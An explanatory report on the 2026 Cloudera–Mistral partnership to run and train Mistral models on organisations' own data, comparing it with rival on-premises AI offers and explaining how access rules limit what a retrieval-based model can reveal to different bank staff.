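# Cloudera and Mistral's partnership to run and train AI on organisations' own data

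## What Cloudera and Mistral announced

In September 2026 Cloudera, a US company that sells software for storing and analysing large amounts of data, and Mistral, a French developer of AI models, announced a partnership. They plan to build Mistral's models into Cloudera's platform, along with Forge, Mistral's system for training models on an organisation's own data. A bank that already keeps its records on the platform could then run an AI model there and train it on those records without sending them to an outside AI service. The companies promise this will work even on networks cut off from the internet.

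Both companies date the announcement to 10 September, when Cloudera (2026) issued a press release and Mistral (2026) published a shorter post under the same title. At least one news report, SiliconANGLE's *Cloudera brings Mistral AI’s frontier models into its secure hybrid data environments* (2026), is from 9 September and places the announcement that day at EVOLVE26, Cloudera's customer conference, in São Paulo. The schedule in Cloudera's *EVOLVE26 Pre-Day Agenda at a Glance* probably explains the difference. The main programme was on Thursday 10 September, after invitation-only sessions, so some people may well have had the news a day early.

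### Some terms

A model of the kind Mistral makes is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights, which determine what the model does. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about four characters of English, and AI services usually charge by the token.

An organisation can use a model without holding its weights file by sending requests over the internet, through a public API, to a model that the provider hosts. The text of every request then ends up on the provider's machines. Alternatively, an organisation with suitable hardware can obtain the weights and run the model on-premises, meaning in its own data centre. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run under the developer's licence.

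Some organisations go further and air-gap their most sensitive systems, keeping them on a network with no connection to outside networks. These systems can't reach a public API, so anyone selling AI for them has to supply the model's weights in some form. A company with many such customers therefore needs a model developer that is willing to provide its weights.

Both companies often use the marketing term "sovereign". Mistral defines sovereign AI as AI that keeps data, models, computing and operations under the customer's control. A day after the announcement, the French trade site LeMagIT judged in *Mistral AI et Cloudera s'allient autour de l'IA privée* (2026) that the talk of sovereignty needs qualifying, and that the alliance is above all about private AI for banks, industry and the public sector. *Cloudera partners frontier AI lab Mistral to bolster AI readiness* (Tredger, 2026) explains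 the plainer term "private inference" as running the model within the business.

### The two companies

Cloudera began with Hadoop, open-source software that spreads the storage and processing of very large data sets over many ordinary computers. Hof (2026) recalls in *Cloudera propels agentic workflows forward* that its early customers ran Hadoop on-premises and that the company was once slow to embrace the public cloud. The private-equity firms KKR and Clayton, Dubilier & Rice bought Cloudera in 2021 and took it off the stock market. Today it sells a "hybrid" platform, which lets a customer manage its data with the same software on public clouds, in its own data centre or across both. In August 2026, a month before the Mistral deal, it launched the newest version, Cloudera Anywhere Cloud, for deploying and managing AI applications in all of those places.

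The customers matter more here than the software. In a February 2026 release, Cloudera listed healthcare, car making, telecoms and government among its markets, and named Taipei Fubon Commercial Bank, Axis Bank and Bank Negara Indonesia as organisations it works with. Organisations like these hold many records about people and face rules on where those records may go. Many never moved everything to the cloud. Sanjeev Mohan, an analyst whom SiliconANGLE (2025) interviewed at Cloudera's conference, saw this as an opportunity for the company, because AI has to be brought to the data and Cloudera started out on-premises. Cloudera now uses that history as a selling point, though it looked like a handicap ten years ago.

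Mistral is much younger than Cloudera. It was founded in 2023, is based in France and became known for its open-weight models. It sells models, software and infrastructure to companies and public institutions in Europe, North America and Asia. In March 2026 it launched Forge, which expanded its business of helping customers make their own models.

The partnership gives Mistral a way into organisations that are hard to reach from outside. Mistral writes that it has talked with many large companies in financial services, manufacturing and telecoms, and that Cloudera was often a supplier they had in common. Cloudera gets a model developer that is politically acceptable to customers. *Enterprise AI strategy sees Cloudera bringing models to the data* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview in which Cloudera's product director, Wim Stoop, called Mistral "a very easy choice" because European customers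 like having a French company supply both the models and everything around them. Steve McDowell, an analyst at NAND Research, told SiliconANGLE that most open-weight models come from China and that some companies worry about where their models come from. Mistral offers those companies a known model from a known firm.

The arrangement is not exclusive, at least on Cloudera's side. Mistral joins Cloudera's partner programme, the Enterprise AI Ecosystem, whose earlier members include Anthropic, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA. Cloudera added ServiceNow, Fundamental, Galileo.ai and Pulse in September 2025 (Cloudera, 2025). Its stated reason for giving Mistral a special place is that customers will be able to customise Mistral's models, as well as use them, beside the data they already manage.

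### Thirty exabytes

The figure of 30 exabytes, or 30 billion gigabytes, recurs in the announcement. Cloudera writes that customers will be able to run their own models and applications "across 30 exabytes of data", which does not imply that Mistral's models will learn from all of it.

Kamal Brar, who runs partnerships at Mistral, describes the 30 exabytes in Mistral's post as customer-managed data on Cloudera's platform. The figure is a total over all of Cloudera's customers. Each customer controls its own part and, under the deal as announced, trains or runs a model on that part only. Even a company with ten petabytes holds only about one three-thousandth of the total. The announcement doesn't give Mistral access to any of the data, and the two companies are selling the ability to keep outsiders away from it.

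If the 30 exabytes were all plain English text, at one byte per character and four characters per token, they would come to about 7.5 × 10^18 tokens, or some 900 million for every person alive. People have not written that much, so most of the data must be something else, such as transaction tables, machine logs, sensor readings, images and backups. T-Mobile, for instance, appeared on the programme of Cloudera's 2025 conference with a system that streams more than 10 million events a second from its network. Such data can be very valuable to the company that owns it, but a language model cannot process it the way it processes a book, and someone has to decide which parts are worth turning into training material.

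Hadoop's file system stores every block of data three times by default to protect against disk failures, and neither company states whether the 30 exabytes include these copies. The figure is decent evidence that Cloudera's customers have a lot of data on its platform, but very weak evidence of how much they could usefully train on, and it doesn't indicate how many customers will train models on their data.

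### The parts of the deal

Cloudera's release describes four pieces of work. They differ in how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Part | What customers are to get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models for inference | Mistral's reasoning, chat, coding, document and voice models on Cloudera's platform, in public or private clouds, on-premises or air-gapped | Promised in September, without a date. Hands-on sessions on the programme in New York in October |
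| Forge for training | A way to train and customise models on their own data, in an environment they control | Promised in September, without a date |
| Tools for developers and agents | Ways to question company data in conversation, write software with AI help and build agents that carry out tasks | Promised in September, without a date, and only in Cloudera's text |
| Edge devices | Inference close to where data arises, in places with no connection, little computing power or no time to wait for a distant server | The companies "intend to collaborate" |

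The rest of the partnership builds on inference. Customers run the models where their data is, on infrastructure they choose, and no longer depend entirely on a public API whose bill grows with use. Cloudera emphasises this last point, saying the arrangement gives customers more control over the "economics" of AI. In its release, Cloudera promises flexibility over what to run and where, but does not promise a lower total cost.

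Forge is the more ambitious part, and McDowell found it the most compelling. In Mistral's post, Abhas Ricky, Cloudera's chief business officer, said he would like customers to train on "the loan decisions, the production runs, the network telemetry that no one else has." He sees general-purpose models as the starting point and thinks the advantage comes from models trained on decades of a company's own records. He describes these models as intelligence that customers "own outright". It is an open question for each customer whether training on such records would produce a better model for the job than a general one with good access to them, and the companies offered no results either way.

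The tools for developers and agents are the vaguest part of the announcement. Cloudera gives a few examples, such as asking questions of company data in ordinary language, and says all of this can happen within the customer's own environment, but it doesn't name a product. Mistral's post leaves these tools out, listing only inference and custom models as what the companies "are announcing today".

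In the opening paragraphs of its announcement, Cloudera says the partnership "will enable" customers to run AI at the edge, as well as in the cloud and the data centre. Further down, it says only that the two companies intend to work on edge computing. Mistral lists public and private clouds, on-premises sites and air-gapped sites, but not the edge. A buyer who needs models on factory machines or in vehicles would be safer treating edge support as a research plan.

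Almost everything else is in the future tense as well. The companies "will combine" their products, and organisations "will be able to" train models. SiliconANGLE's report put much of this in the present tense, describing Cloudera as already giving organisations a way to run AI on their most sensitive information. It also made a stronger safety claim than either company did, saying that customers can feed petabytes into Mistral's models knowing that the data will "never escape" their environment. Cloudera promises that the arrangement does not *require* sensitive information to leave the customer's control, and Mistral writes that data "can remain" within boundaries the customer defines. Hosting the model inside the organisation avoids sending data to an AI company in requests, but data could still get out through a careless employee or an intruder.

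Tredger reports that the companies also expect the partnership to help organisations get their data ready for AI, though it is not clear which of the four parts would do this. Running a model alongside an organisation's records does not clean them up, so customers still have to do that with the tools they already have.

### What the companies left out

Customers will be able to buy the joint products through Cloudera's enterprise sales team and its partners, with "additional integrations and capabilities rolling out over time." The word "additional" implies that something was ready in September, but the companies did not say what.

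Cloudera and Mistral gave no price, so outsiders cannot check the argument about costs. This is common for software sold through a sales team, where each large customer negotiates its own contract. The companies also gave no delivery date for any part, and they described the kinds of task the models are for without naming the models. They did not set out the licence terms on which a customer would hold the weights or a model it had trained from them, which is a large omission because ownership is the deal's selling point.

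The companies named no joint customer. Mistral refers to "our joint customers" more than once, so some organisations presumably buy from both companies. That does not mean they run Mistral's models on Cloudera's platform, and neither announcement names an organisation that has done so. Cloudera's page for its October conference in New York, *Welcome to the Future of Data & AI at EVOLVE26*, advertises talks on AI in production from ExxonMobil, Marriott, IQVIA and the Argentine energy company YPF. These companies work with Cloudera, but the page does not connect them with Mistral.

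The last detail missing from the announcement is how money moves between the two partners. Cloudera might pay Mistral for the right to resell its models, Mistral might give Cloudera a share of each sale, or customers might sign a separate contract with each company. The arrangement matters to buyers because it affects who has to fix a model that doesn't work properly and what happens to the service if the partners fall out.

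SiliconANGLE called the deal a "massive, nine-figure strategic partnership", which means at least 100 million and less than a billion, presumably in dollars. The report gives no source or breakdown for the number, and neither company's text contains any sum. The figure could well be right, since a reporter who had the story a day early may have had more than the press release to go on. But it could describe very different things. It could mean that Cloudera has promised to pay Mistral 100 million dollars for licences, a serious commitment that would give both companies a strong reason to finish the integration. It could also mean only that the two hope to sell 100 million dollars' worth of joint products over several years, which would commit neither of them to anything. Until someone explains what the figure counts, it should carry very little weight in a decision to buy.

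### From October to the end of November

The next news came in the last week of October, when EVOLVE26 reached New York. TheCUBE, SiliconANGLE's livestreaming studio, produced much of the coverage from there. SiliconANGLE (2025) disclosed that theCUBE was a paid media partner at the 2025 conference and that Cloudera sponsored its coverage but had no editorial control over it. The 2026 articles by Hof and Stevens, and the write-up of the joint interview described below, also refer readers to a disclosure. The analyst in Hof's preview of the event, Paul Nashawaty, works for theCUBE's own research arm. These pieces show what executives at the two companies want buyers to hear, but they are poor evidence of whether the software works. SiliconANGLE's September report has no such notice and quotes an outside commentator, McDowell, but he too was responding to an announcement and does not mention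 having tried the software.

On 27 October Cloudera issued a release on the growth of its partner programme. *Cloudera rozwija ekosystem AI dla przedsiębiorstw* (Chum, 2026), a Polish article of 12 November, covers what appears to be the same news. Although the Mistral partnership dates from September, the article lists Mistral as a new partner, together with VAST Data for infrastructure, Neo4j for organising company knowledge and Cartesia for voice. The idea is that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, need all of these at once: data with its connections intact, a model to suit the task, an interface that responds quickly and machines that keep the data flowing. Anywhere Cloud is meant to combine them in one product under one set of controls.

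In the New York programme, Cloudera advertised "joint hands-on sessions with Mistral AI", in which attendees could try Cloudera's data services. This is the best public sign that some part of the integration runs, but a workshop on equipment the vendors chose is a much less demanding test than a bank's own security review of the same software.

At the conference, theCUBE's hosts also interviewed Ricky together with Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer. Gayton (2026) wrote up the interview on 29 October in *Cloudera and Mistral connect open-weight models to data*, which adds a few details missing from the September texts. The portfolio includes Mistral Large 4, whose open weights Mistral had just released. Joint teams of engineers from the two companies help customers choose a model and the infrastructure to run it on. This suggests that customers should expect a consulting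 project, at least at first, rather than a feature they can turn on in software they already own.

Janiewicz also gave a reason for wanting open weights that has little to do with secrecy. Companies need to own their models, she said, "so that the day somebody decides to unplug them, they have business continuity." A provider can withdraw a model from its public API, or cut off a country or a customer, and anyone who depends on that API then has to find a replacement quickly. A copy of the weights on the customer's own disks keeps working, but it won't improve without new versions from Mistral, and the customer needs people who can keep it running.

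Gayton named financial services, the public sector and manufacturing as sources of demand. Janiewicz gave banks' customer identity checks and the car industry's crash testing as examples of work central to a business. Both are plausible uses for a model trained on a company's own files, but she named no customer and gave no results for either.

Stoop returned to cost in an interview with theCUBE, which Stevens wrote up on 2 November. He thinks the price of heavy use is the biggest obstacle for companies that want to get beyond trial projects, because with a public provider "the more you use your model, the more you get hit on cost." This is a fair description of paying by the token, but it leaves out the cost of the machines that customers must buy or rent to host the model themselves. Stoop gave no figures for either cost.

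Business Quarter's *Cloudera expands sovereign enterprise AI offering* (2026), of 27 November, describes the most recent step, a package called Cloudera for Digital Sovereignty, announced at the Madrid edition of the conference. It combines Cloudera's existing data software, its AI features and a set of European partners. The Mistral partnership is the part that lets customers deploy and customise models on infrastructure they control. Most of the changes concern where that infrastructure can be. Cloudera is working with three European cloud providers, Exoscale, STACKIT and Aruba, and with Data Reply, a firm that installs such systems. STACKIT and Aruba are to support managed deployments, where someone else handles much of the daily running of the software but the customer chooses the jurisdiction it runs in.

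This widens the offer to organisations that want their data under European law but don't want to run a data centre. Public buyers are already paying for this kind of hosting. In April the European Commission awarded four contracts for sovereign cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years, and STACKIT was among the winners. Business Quarter does not link these contracts to Cloudera's software or Mistral's models. Its report on the Madrid package gives no price for the Mistral part and no date for Forge, and it names no customer.

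## Deciding whether to run the model next to the data

An organisation that wants AI to work on its own records has to decide where the model will run. It can send requests to a public API, use a model that a large cloud company such as Amazon or Google operates and offers through the organisation's cloud account, or self-host, which means running the model on machines that it owns, or rents and controls. Cloudera and Mistral are mainly selling self-hosting. Whether that is worth the effort depends partly on what data leaves the organisation under each option.

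### One question about a loan

Suppose a loan officer at a bank asks a model whether a borrower has broken any condition of a loan. The model has no information about the borrower, so the bank's software first finds the relevant documents and adds them to the request, a technique known as retrieval. If it finds 20 pages of contract, payment history and letters, at 3,000 characters a page, they add 60,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens. The bank sends the model this same text, including the borrower's name, income and debts, wherever the model runs.

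With a public API, the bank sends encrypted text over the internet to the model's provider, whose machines decrypt it for the model to process. One question sends about 60 kilobytes, and the rest of the archive stays at the bank, so Cloudera's Wim Stoop was exaggerating when he summed up the approach his company rejects as "Just give us all your data" in the interview that Stevens wrote up. But if 2,000 staff each ask ten such questions every working day, some 300 gigabytes of loan papers pass through the provider's machines in a year, and those are the files the bank is actively using.

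The contract determines what data the provider keeps afterwards, and it is easy to buy the wrong one. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, sells them through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in two ways. In one of these, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles login and billing, according to AWS's documentation. Customers who want "zero data retention" on that service must arrange it through an Anthropic account representative, according to claudekit, a third-party guide for developers. A bank that doesn't ask for this should assume that Anthropic stores some of the bank's data, and that an authorised employee or a successful intruder could read it.

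Amazon Bedrock runs Claude in the private area of a large cloud. AWS operates the model there, and Anthropic names AWS as the company that processes the requests. The loan papers go to AWS, but Anthropic has no access to them, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). If the bank already keeps its loan files on AWS, no new company receives them. The bank can also keep a record of its requests in its AWS account, under the same settings as its other files there.

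If the bank self-hosts in its own data centre, the request crosses only the bank's internal network. Only the bank's administrators and any outside engineers it lets in could read the request, and those engineers may well include Cloudera or Mistral staff during setup. The bank also decides what to store, which is easy to get wrong. If it logs every request for auditors, the log is a second copy of the loan papers and needs access rules as strict as those on the originals.

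### Why move the model

The reason sellers give most often for running the model next to the data is confidentiality. Steve McDowell, the analyst at NAND Research, told SiliconANGLE in September that security chiefs fear that an AI company will train on their data and so help their competitors, and that the data will leak. Business contracts now address the fear about training fairly well. Amazon writes that neither AWS nor the model developers train on customers' content. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* that Google also promised not to train on business data when it added OpenAI's models to its cloud in a private preview in October.

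Leaks are harder to rule out by contract. A provider that deletes each request immediately leaves less for a thief to steal, but the customer has to trust that the deletion happens. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes The Register, which called a no-retention pledge "a promise rather than a technical barrier." Providers have strong reasons to keep such promises, since they could lose their biggest customers by breaking one. A bank that never sends its data to a provider doesn't need the promise, but it has to keep intruders out by itself, and a large cloud company may be better at that than a medium-sized bank.

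Sometimes an organisation has to run the model next to the data. Amazon notes that some countries and regulated industries require certain data to stay on-premises. This rules out using a public API or an ordinary cloud account with that data. Air-gapped systems can't use either one. Rules that only require data to stay in a country are easier to meet, because a cloud company with a data centre there may be enough. Whether a foreign government could still demand the data is a separate legal question.

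The size of the data is a weak reason to run the model next to it when the model only answers questions, because retrieval sends so little. Size matters more when the model has to go through the whole archive or train on it. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, one petabyte takes just over nine days to move at full speed, while a one-terabyte model file takes less than 15 minutes. For work on that scale, it makes sense to bring the model to the data even if secrecy is not a concern.

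### Why leave it where it is

Developers of the strongest models mostly don't release the weights, so a customer that hosts its own model usually has to accept a somewhat weaker one. On hard tasks, the weaker model's errors can outweigh privacy and every other benefit of self-hosting, for example when a bank relies on its answer about a loan.

Self-hosting also requires a company to buy expensive servers, storage and networking, and to employ qualified engineers to set everything up and keep it running (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). A bank may find the engineers harder to get than the equipment, because it competes with technology companies to hire them. Customers of a public API need neither, and they don't pay for machines that sit idle overnight.

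Updates arrive more slowly the further the model is from its developer. According to claudekit, the service that Anthropic runs typically gets new features on the same day as Anthropic's own API, while Bedrock gets them on Amazon's schedule. On an air-gapped network, someone has to carry each new version in, and the organisation will want to inspect and test it first. A bank may prefer this, since a model that changes without warning is hard to audit, but the bank's model will often be a version or two behind.

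A public API suits text that isn't secret, such as published company accounts, and occasional hard problems that need the best model available. It is also the cheapest way to test whether AI helps with a task, using invented or anonymised loan files. A private cloud area suits an organisation whose records are already in that cloud, especially if demand rises and falls a lot. Self-hosting suits heavy, steady work on sensitive records best, such as extracting the same twelve details from every loan file each night, and it is often the only option on a cut-off network. Many banks will want more than one of these, and will then need a reliable way to stop staff from pasting a loan file into the wrong one.

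### Do the big developers insist on having the data?

McDowell thought the Cloudera deal was more flexible than the offerings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, "which all require you to bring your data to them." If that were true, any organisation that had to keep its data in-house would need an open-weight model, and Mistral would have an obvious advantage.

McDowell's remark was already wrong about Google. Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's cloud software on hardware in a customer's own data centre, and Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version on 27 August 2025. SiliconANGLE, which printed the remark, had covered the launch a year earlier in *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* also describes a connected version, which runs on hardware that Google manages on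 the customer's site. Customers who want someone else to host the machines can use Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers Gemini in both forms, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported on 30 October that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on Google's air-gapped cloud. Google had also released a preview of a search tool that does roughly what the loan officer's software does, for text, audio and video, while keeping the data inside the network. Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, so air-gapped customers do not necessarily get its best. The platform now supports Mistral's models too, which makes Google a direct competitor to Cloudera for some of this business.

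McDowell was closer to the truth about Anthropic. In September, customers could use Bedrock to keep their data away from Anthropic, but they still had to send it to a cloud. At the start of December 2026, Amazon announced that Claude could run in customers' own data centres for the first time, through AWS AI Factories, a service AWS (2025) launched a year earlier. OpenAI's models are coming to AI Factories too, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026). OpenAI had already released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, which anyone with the hardware can run beside their data. McDowell may have been thinking only of the companies' strongest models.

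An AI Factory is a set of AWS machines inside the customer's building. The customer provides the space, electricity and cooling, and AWS installs and operates the machines. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months once the data centre is ready, according to Business Quarter. A machine in the building would answer the loan officer's request. AWS says that its new security hardware, Nitro v7, prevents even its own staff from seeing the request or the answer. Cornelißen looked for an independent check of this claim and found none.

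Business Quarter explains that the factory is still linked to an AWS region (one of Amazon's ordinary cloud sites) for management, but the customer's data stays inside unless the customer connects it to other services. Cornelißen points out that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running the factory with no connection at all, so it doesn't replace an air-gapped system. Customers can get Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, but access to the Fable models depends on the country.

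Running Claude on-premises is also very new. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) notes that the companies have not announced a price, a date for general availability or whether UK customers can have it. Wheatley writes that the Turkish bank Akbank is already using Claude this way for customer support and risk management, but Amazon lists Akbank only among organisations "looking to bring" Claude on-premises, along with the oil company Petrobras and the legal technology firm Forlex. Amazon's wording is probably more accurate, because it would have every reason to advertise a customer already using the system.

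According to 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, Google plans to offer an in-between option by putting Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of its cloud that local partners operate. The partner could keep the system running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and could block updates. Google has not set a launch date, and each deployment in France and some other strictly regulated places would need its own approval.

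| Offer | Who operates it | Without an outside connection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | The customer or a contractor | Yes | Generally available |
| Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated | A local partner | For up to 12 months | Planned, no date |
| Claude in an AWS AI Factory | AWS | Not described | Announced, no public price |
| Mistral's models on Cloudera | The customer or a partner it chooses | Promised | Announced, no date or public price |

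Only the training part of McDowell's claim still stands. He was praising Forge for letting companies build a customised model without moving their data, whereas the Claude offer is for inference. Cornelißen also found no statement that customers can own Claude's weights or take them away. He concludes that on-premises Claude is a much better option for customers who worry that the provider can see their data, but does not help those who need to carry on if the provider withdraws. For those customers he recommends open models, as Mistral's Marjorie Janiewicz did in October.

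The competition may be partly a response to companies like Mistral. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, observes that businesses increasingly run open models on their own hardware, and that AI Factories let Claude run in data centres that would otherwise be closed to a proprietary model. In September, Cloudera and Mistral could fairly present private AI as a gap in the market, but by December they had to explain why a bank should choose their version.

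### Rival deals between data platforms and AI developers

The closest comparison is with Snowflake, a US company whose data platform runs in the large public clouds. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year, $200 million agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the deal would make Claude available to more than 12,600 Snowflake customers through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and that the two companies would sell AI agents together. Inference therefore runs in a public cloud, where Snowflake's customers already keep their data. This lets Snowflake claim, as Cloudera does, to bring AI to the data, though not for a bank that has to keep its loan files on its own premises.

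Snowflake's deal with Anthropic was much further along when the companies announced it. Snowflake reported that thousands of its customers were already processing trillions of Claude tokens a month on its platform. Six months later, in June 2026, Snowflake (2026) said Claude powered its coding tool and Snowflake Intelligence, its assistant for questions about company data. Cloudera and Mistral have published no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their reported "nine-figure" deal is similar.

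Mistral partnered with the data platform Snowflake in 2024, and Snowflake's main competitor, Databricks, signed deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Partnerships with well-known AI developers are now normal for data platforms, so they are little evidence of a product's quality.

### What Cloudera adds

Mistral also reaches private data centres through companies other than Cloudera. Dell combines its servers with Mistral's models, Le Chat Enterprise (Mistral's AI assistant for companies), and connectors that let the assistant read a customer's files. The Japanese IT services company NTT Data builds and manages whole systems for its clients, according to RCR Wireless' *NTT Data and Mistral AI join forces on managed sovereign enterprise AI*. Its early projects with Mistral include a patent-search tool for the Luxembourg firm Dennemeyer and a platform for Luxembourg's banks and insurers.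 Customers without a data centre can use Outscale, the cloud of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Outscale has offered Le Chat Enterprise and Mistral's developer toolkit since November 2025, according to Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025).

A bank can choose among these offers largely by what it lacks. Dell supplies the machines, NTT Data the staff and Outscale the data centre. Cloudera's advantage is that it already manages its existing customers' data. None of the other three mentions Forge in describing its offer, which isn't surprising, since Mistral launched Forge only in March 2026.

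A Cloudera customer could also skip all of them and download one of Mistral's open-weight models. The model would be just as capable, because the weights would be the same. The customer could run it on Cloudera's software for running generative AI behind a customer's firewall, which has been on sale since August 2025 (Cloudera, 2025), more than a year before the partnership.

The partnership should reduce the work needed to put the model into use. Someone has to connect it to the loan files, make sure it shows each employee only what they are allowed to see, log its use and fix it when it fails. Cloudera's software already controls access to the data, and extending those controls to the model would be a real gain, provided the integration does this. The joint engineering teams would help with the rest, and Forge would add a way to train the model, which downloading the model alone doesn't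 provide.

Cloudera is also trying to make gradual adoption easier. In *Cloudera builds its AI strategy around deployment flexibility*, Gayton (2026) quotes Paul Gillin as saying that the company is splitting its platform into modules so that customers can upgrade the parts they need. Gillin is an editor at the outlet that covered Cloudera's conference as a paid media partner. With modules, a bank could add one AI feature without replacing its whole data system. It would also become more closely tied to Cloudera, which a bank with good engineers of its own may prefer to avoid.

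Such a bank can find out before the integration is available. If the licence permits, it can download Mistral Large 4, run it on rented machines with a few hundred invented loan files, and note which parts of the job take its engineers the longest. Cloudera should have to demonstrate those parts before the bank pays for them.

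## Preparing the organisation's data and the rules on who may see it

An organisation that runs a model next to its data still has to decide which records the model may read, and for whom. A bank, for example, keeps its payment histories in database tables, and its contracts, letters and internal memos as documents. Cloudera's access rules for tables are well established, but its rules for searching documents by meaning are newer and still in preview in the 2026 documentation.

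In September Cloudera's Abhas Ricky promised customers intelligence "governed inside their own environment". Mistral's post doesn't explain how its models would follow a customer's existing access rules, so Cloudera's documentation for its components is the best guide to what a bank can expect.

### From stored tables to an answer

Apache Iceberg is an open format for storing very large tables. A table consists of many data files and a snapshot, which lists the files that belong to the table at a given moment. Every change produces a new snapshot. Cloudera's *Using Apache Iceberg* describes "time travel", which means querying an older snapshot, and rollback, which restores one. Without snapshots, an AI application that reads the payments table while a nightly job is rewriting it could miss a payment or count it twice. If a borrower later disputed the application's answer, the bank would also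 struggle to reconstruct what the table contained that day.

Programs find these tables through a catalogue, which links each table's name to its current snapshot. In June Cloudera (2026) adopted Apache Polaris, an open-source catalogue that software from different companies can share. Without a shared catalogue, the loan application might read a copy of the payments table that stopped updating last year, and its answer would still look right.

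Trino is a query engine that can combine data from several systems in one request. A bank could use it to match payments in its own data centre with customer details in a public cloud. Otherwise, the bank would have to copy the data into one system first, and each copy would go out of date and need its own access rules. Cloudera (2025) integrated Trino in November 2025 for use in both data centres and public clouds.

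Those rules belong to Shared Data Experience (SDX), the security and governance tools that Cloudera's products share. The most important one here is Apache Ranger, in which administrators write rules on who may see what. Cloudera's *Using row-level filtering for Trino* explains how Ranger can filter a table's rows in Trino, so that a loan officer, for example, sees only the borrowers of one branch. Ranger can also mask a column, and Cloudera's *Using resource-based column masking for Trino* lists options such as showing only the last four characters of an account number or only the year of a date. If each application kept its own rules instead, an employee who changed jobs could lose access in one application and keep it in another.

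Row filters can cause a model to give a wrong answer. If a rule hides every row about a borrower, a query for missed payments returns an empty table, just as it would for someone who has never missed one. The application has to tell the model that the user's access rights may have limited the search, or the model could report a clean record.

Lineage is the record of where each figure came from and what changed it on the way. Cloudera tracks lineage with Octopai, which also follows data from outside Cloudera's platform. If a model's answer puts a firm's debt at 3.4 times its profit, nobody can easily tell without lineage whether the number came from audited accounts or an analyst's spreadsheet. Even with Octopai, the application has to record which tables and documents it used for each answer.

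According to Cloudera's documentation, Ranger's row filters and column masks don't work when its cloud version shares live Iceberg tables with outside platforms. In April Cloudera (2026) advertised this kind of sharing as needing no copies while "maintaining governance", but the bank can only share a whole table or withhold it. If its AI application reads payments through Snowflake or Databricks in this way, the one-branch rule no longer applies, and the bank would have to recreate it on that platform or share a table that contains only that branch.

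Cloudera has contributed a plugin that connects Polaris to Ranger. Organisations could use it to apply their existing Ranger policies to Polaris tables without duplicating the policies, according to Snowflake's *What's New in Apache Polaris™ 1.5*. Apache Polaris lists the feature as a beta, so a bank should test the plugin with its strictest rules before relying on it.

### Two employees ask about the same loan

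Documents need a different kind of search. Software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The vectors are stored in a search index. When an employee asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and picks the passages whose vectors are closest, regardless of who is asking. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes this as a gap between relevance and authorisation, because a confidential memo may well be the best match for a question from someone who has no right to read it.

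Suppose Claire manages a bank's loan to a haulage firm, and Paul sells card terminals to the same firm. Paul may see the loan contract but not the bank's internal assessments. Both ask the model whether the firm has broken any condition of its loan. The contract requires the firm's debt to stay below three times its annual profit. A credit committee memo records that the ratio reached 3.4 in June.

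Cloudera's guide to document-level security in its search service, Cloudera Semantic Search, shows how the bank could keep the memo from Paul. Each document in the index carries a tag listing the Ranger roles that may see it. When someone searches, the service confirms their identity and gets their roles from Ranger. A plugin then rewrites the query so that it returns only documents with a matching tag.

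| Employee and role | Contract (credit, sales) | Memo (credit only) | What the model can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire, credit | Returned | Returned | Yes, the ratio was 3.4 in June and the limit is 3 |
| Paul, sales | Returned | Withheld | The limit is 3, but the documents he may see don't give the ratio |

The search applies the rule before the model receives any text, so Claire and Paul can use the same model. Paul can't get the memo out of it with a cleverly worded question, because the search doesn't pass the memo to the model when he asks.

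The protection fails if someone copies the memo into the index without its tag. The applications that load documents have to add the tags. To avoid breaking existing searches, the plugin at first admits any document that matches the user's role or has no tag. Paul's search would return the untagged memo, and the model's answer would include the 3.4.

Cloudera's remedy is a script that tags the untagged documents. The bank can then switch to a strict mode that hides any document still missing a tag. However, the standard script gives all the documents it tags the same role, "legacy_read_access". If the bank grants that role to all staff so that their searches keep working, Paul can still read the memo in strict mode. To prevent this, the bank has to recover each document's original permissions, which the script doesn't do.

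The guide lists other gaps. The rule covers searches and counts, so an application that fetches a document by its identifier may not trigger it. Some administrator accounts bypass the rule completely. An AI application should therefore never log in to the index as an administrator, and it has to pass on the identity of the employee who is asking. If it uses one shared account, Ranger checks only that account's roles.

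Shared access is a concern with RAG Studio, Cloudera's ready-made tool for questioning documents. Staff upload files to a "knowledge base", and project settings determine who can open the tool, according to Cloudera's *Using RAG Studio*. By default, the tool keeps the files in the project's storage and the vectors in a separate database, Qdrant, according to *Configuring RAG Studio*. Semantic Search can replace Qdrant, with an optional username and password entered in the settings, which suggests that all users share one login. Neither page describes permissions for individual documents. Unless Cloudera can demonstrate such permissions, a bank should assume that anyone who can use a knowledge base can learn anything in it, and should build separate ones for Claire's team and Paul's.

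AWS has this problem too. Its *Understanding security boundaries with structured data sources* warns that a knowledge base on the Bedrock service has the permissions of the project's role and could reach any data open to that role.

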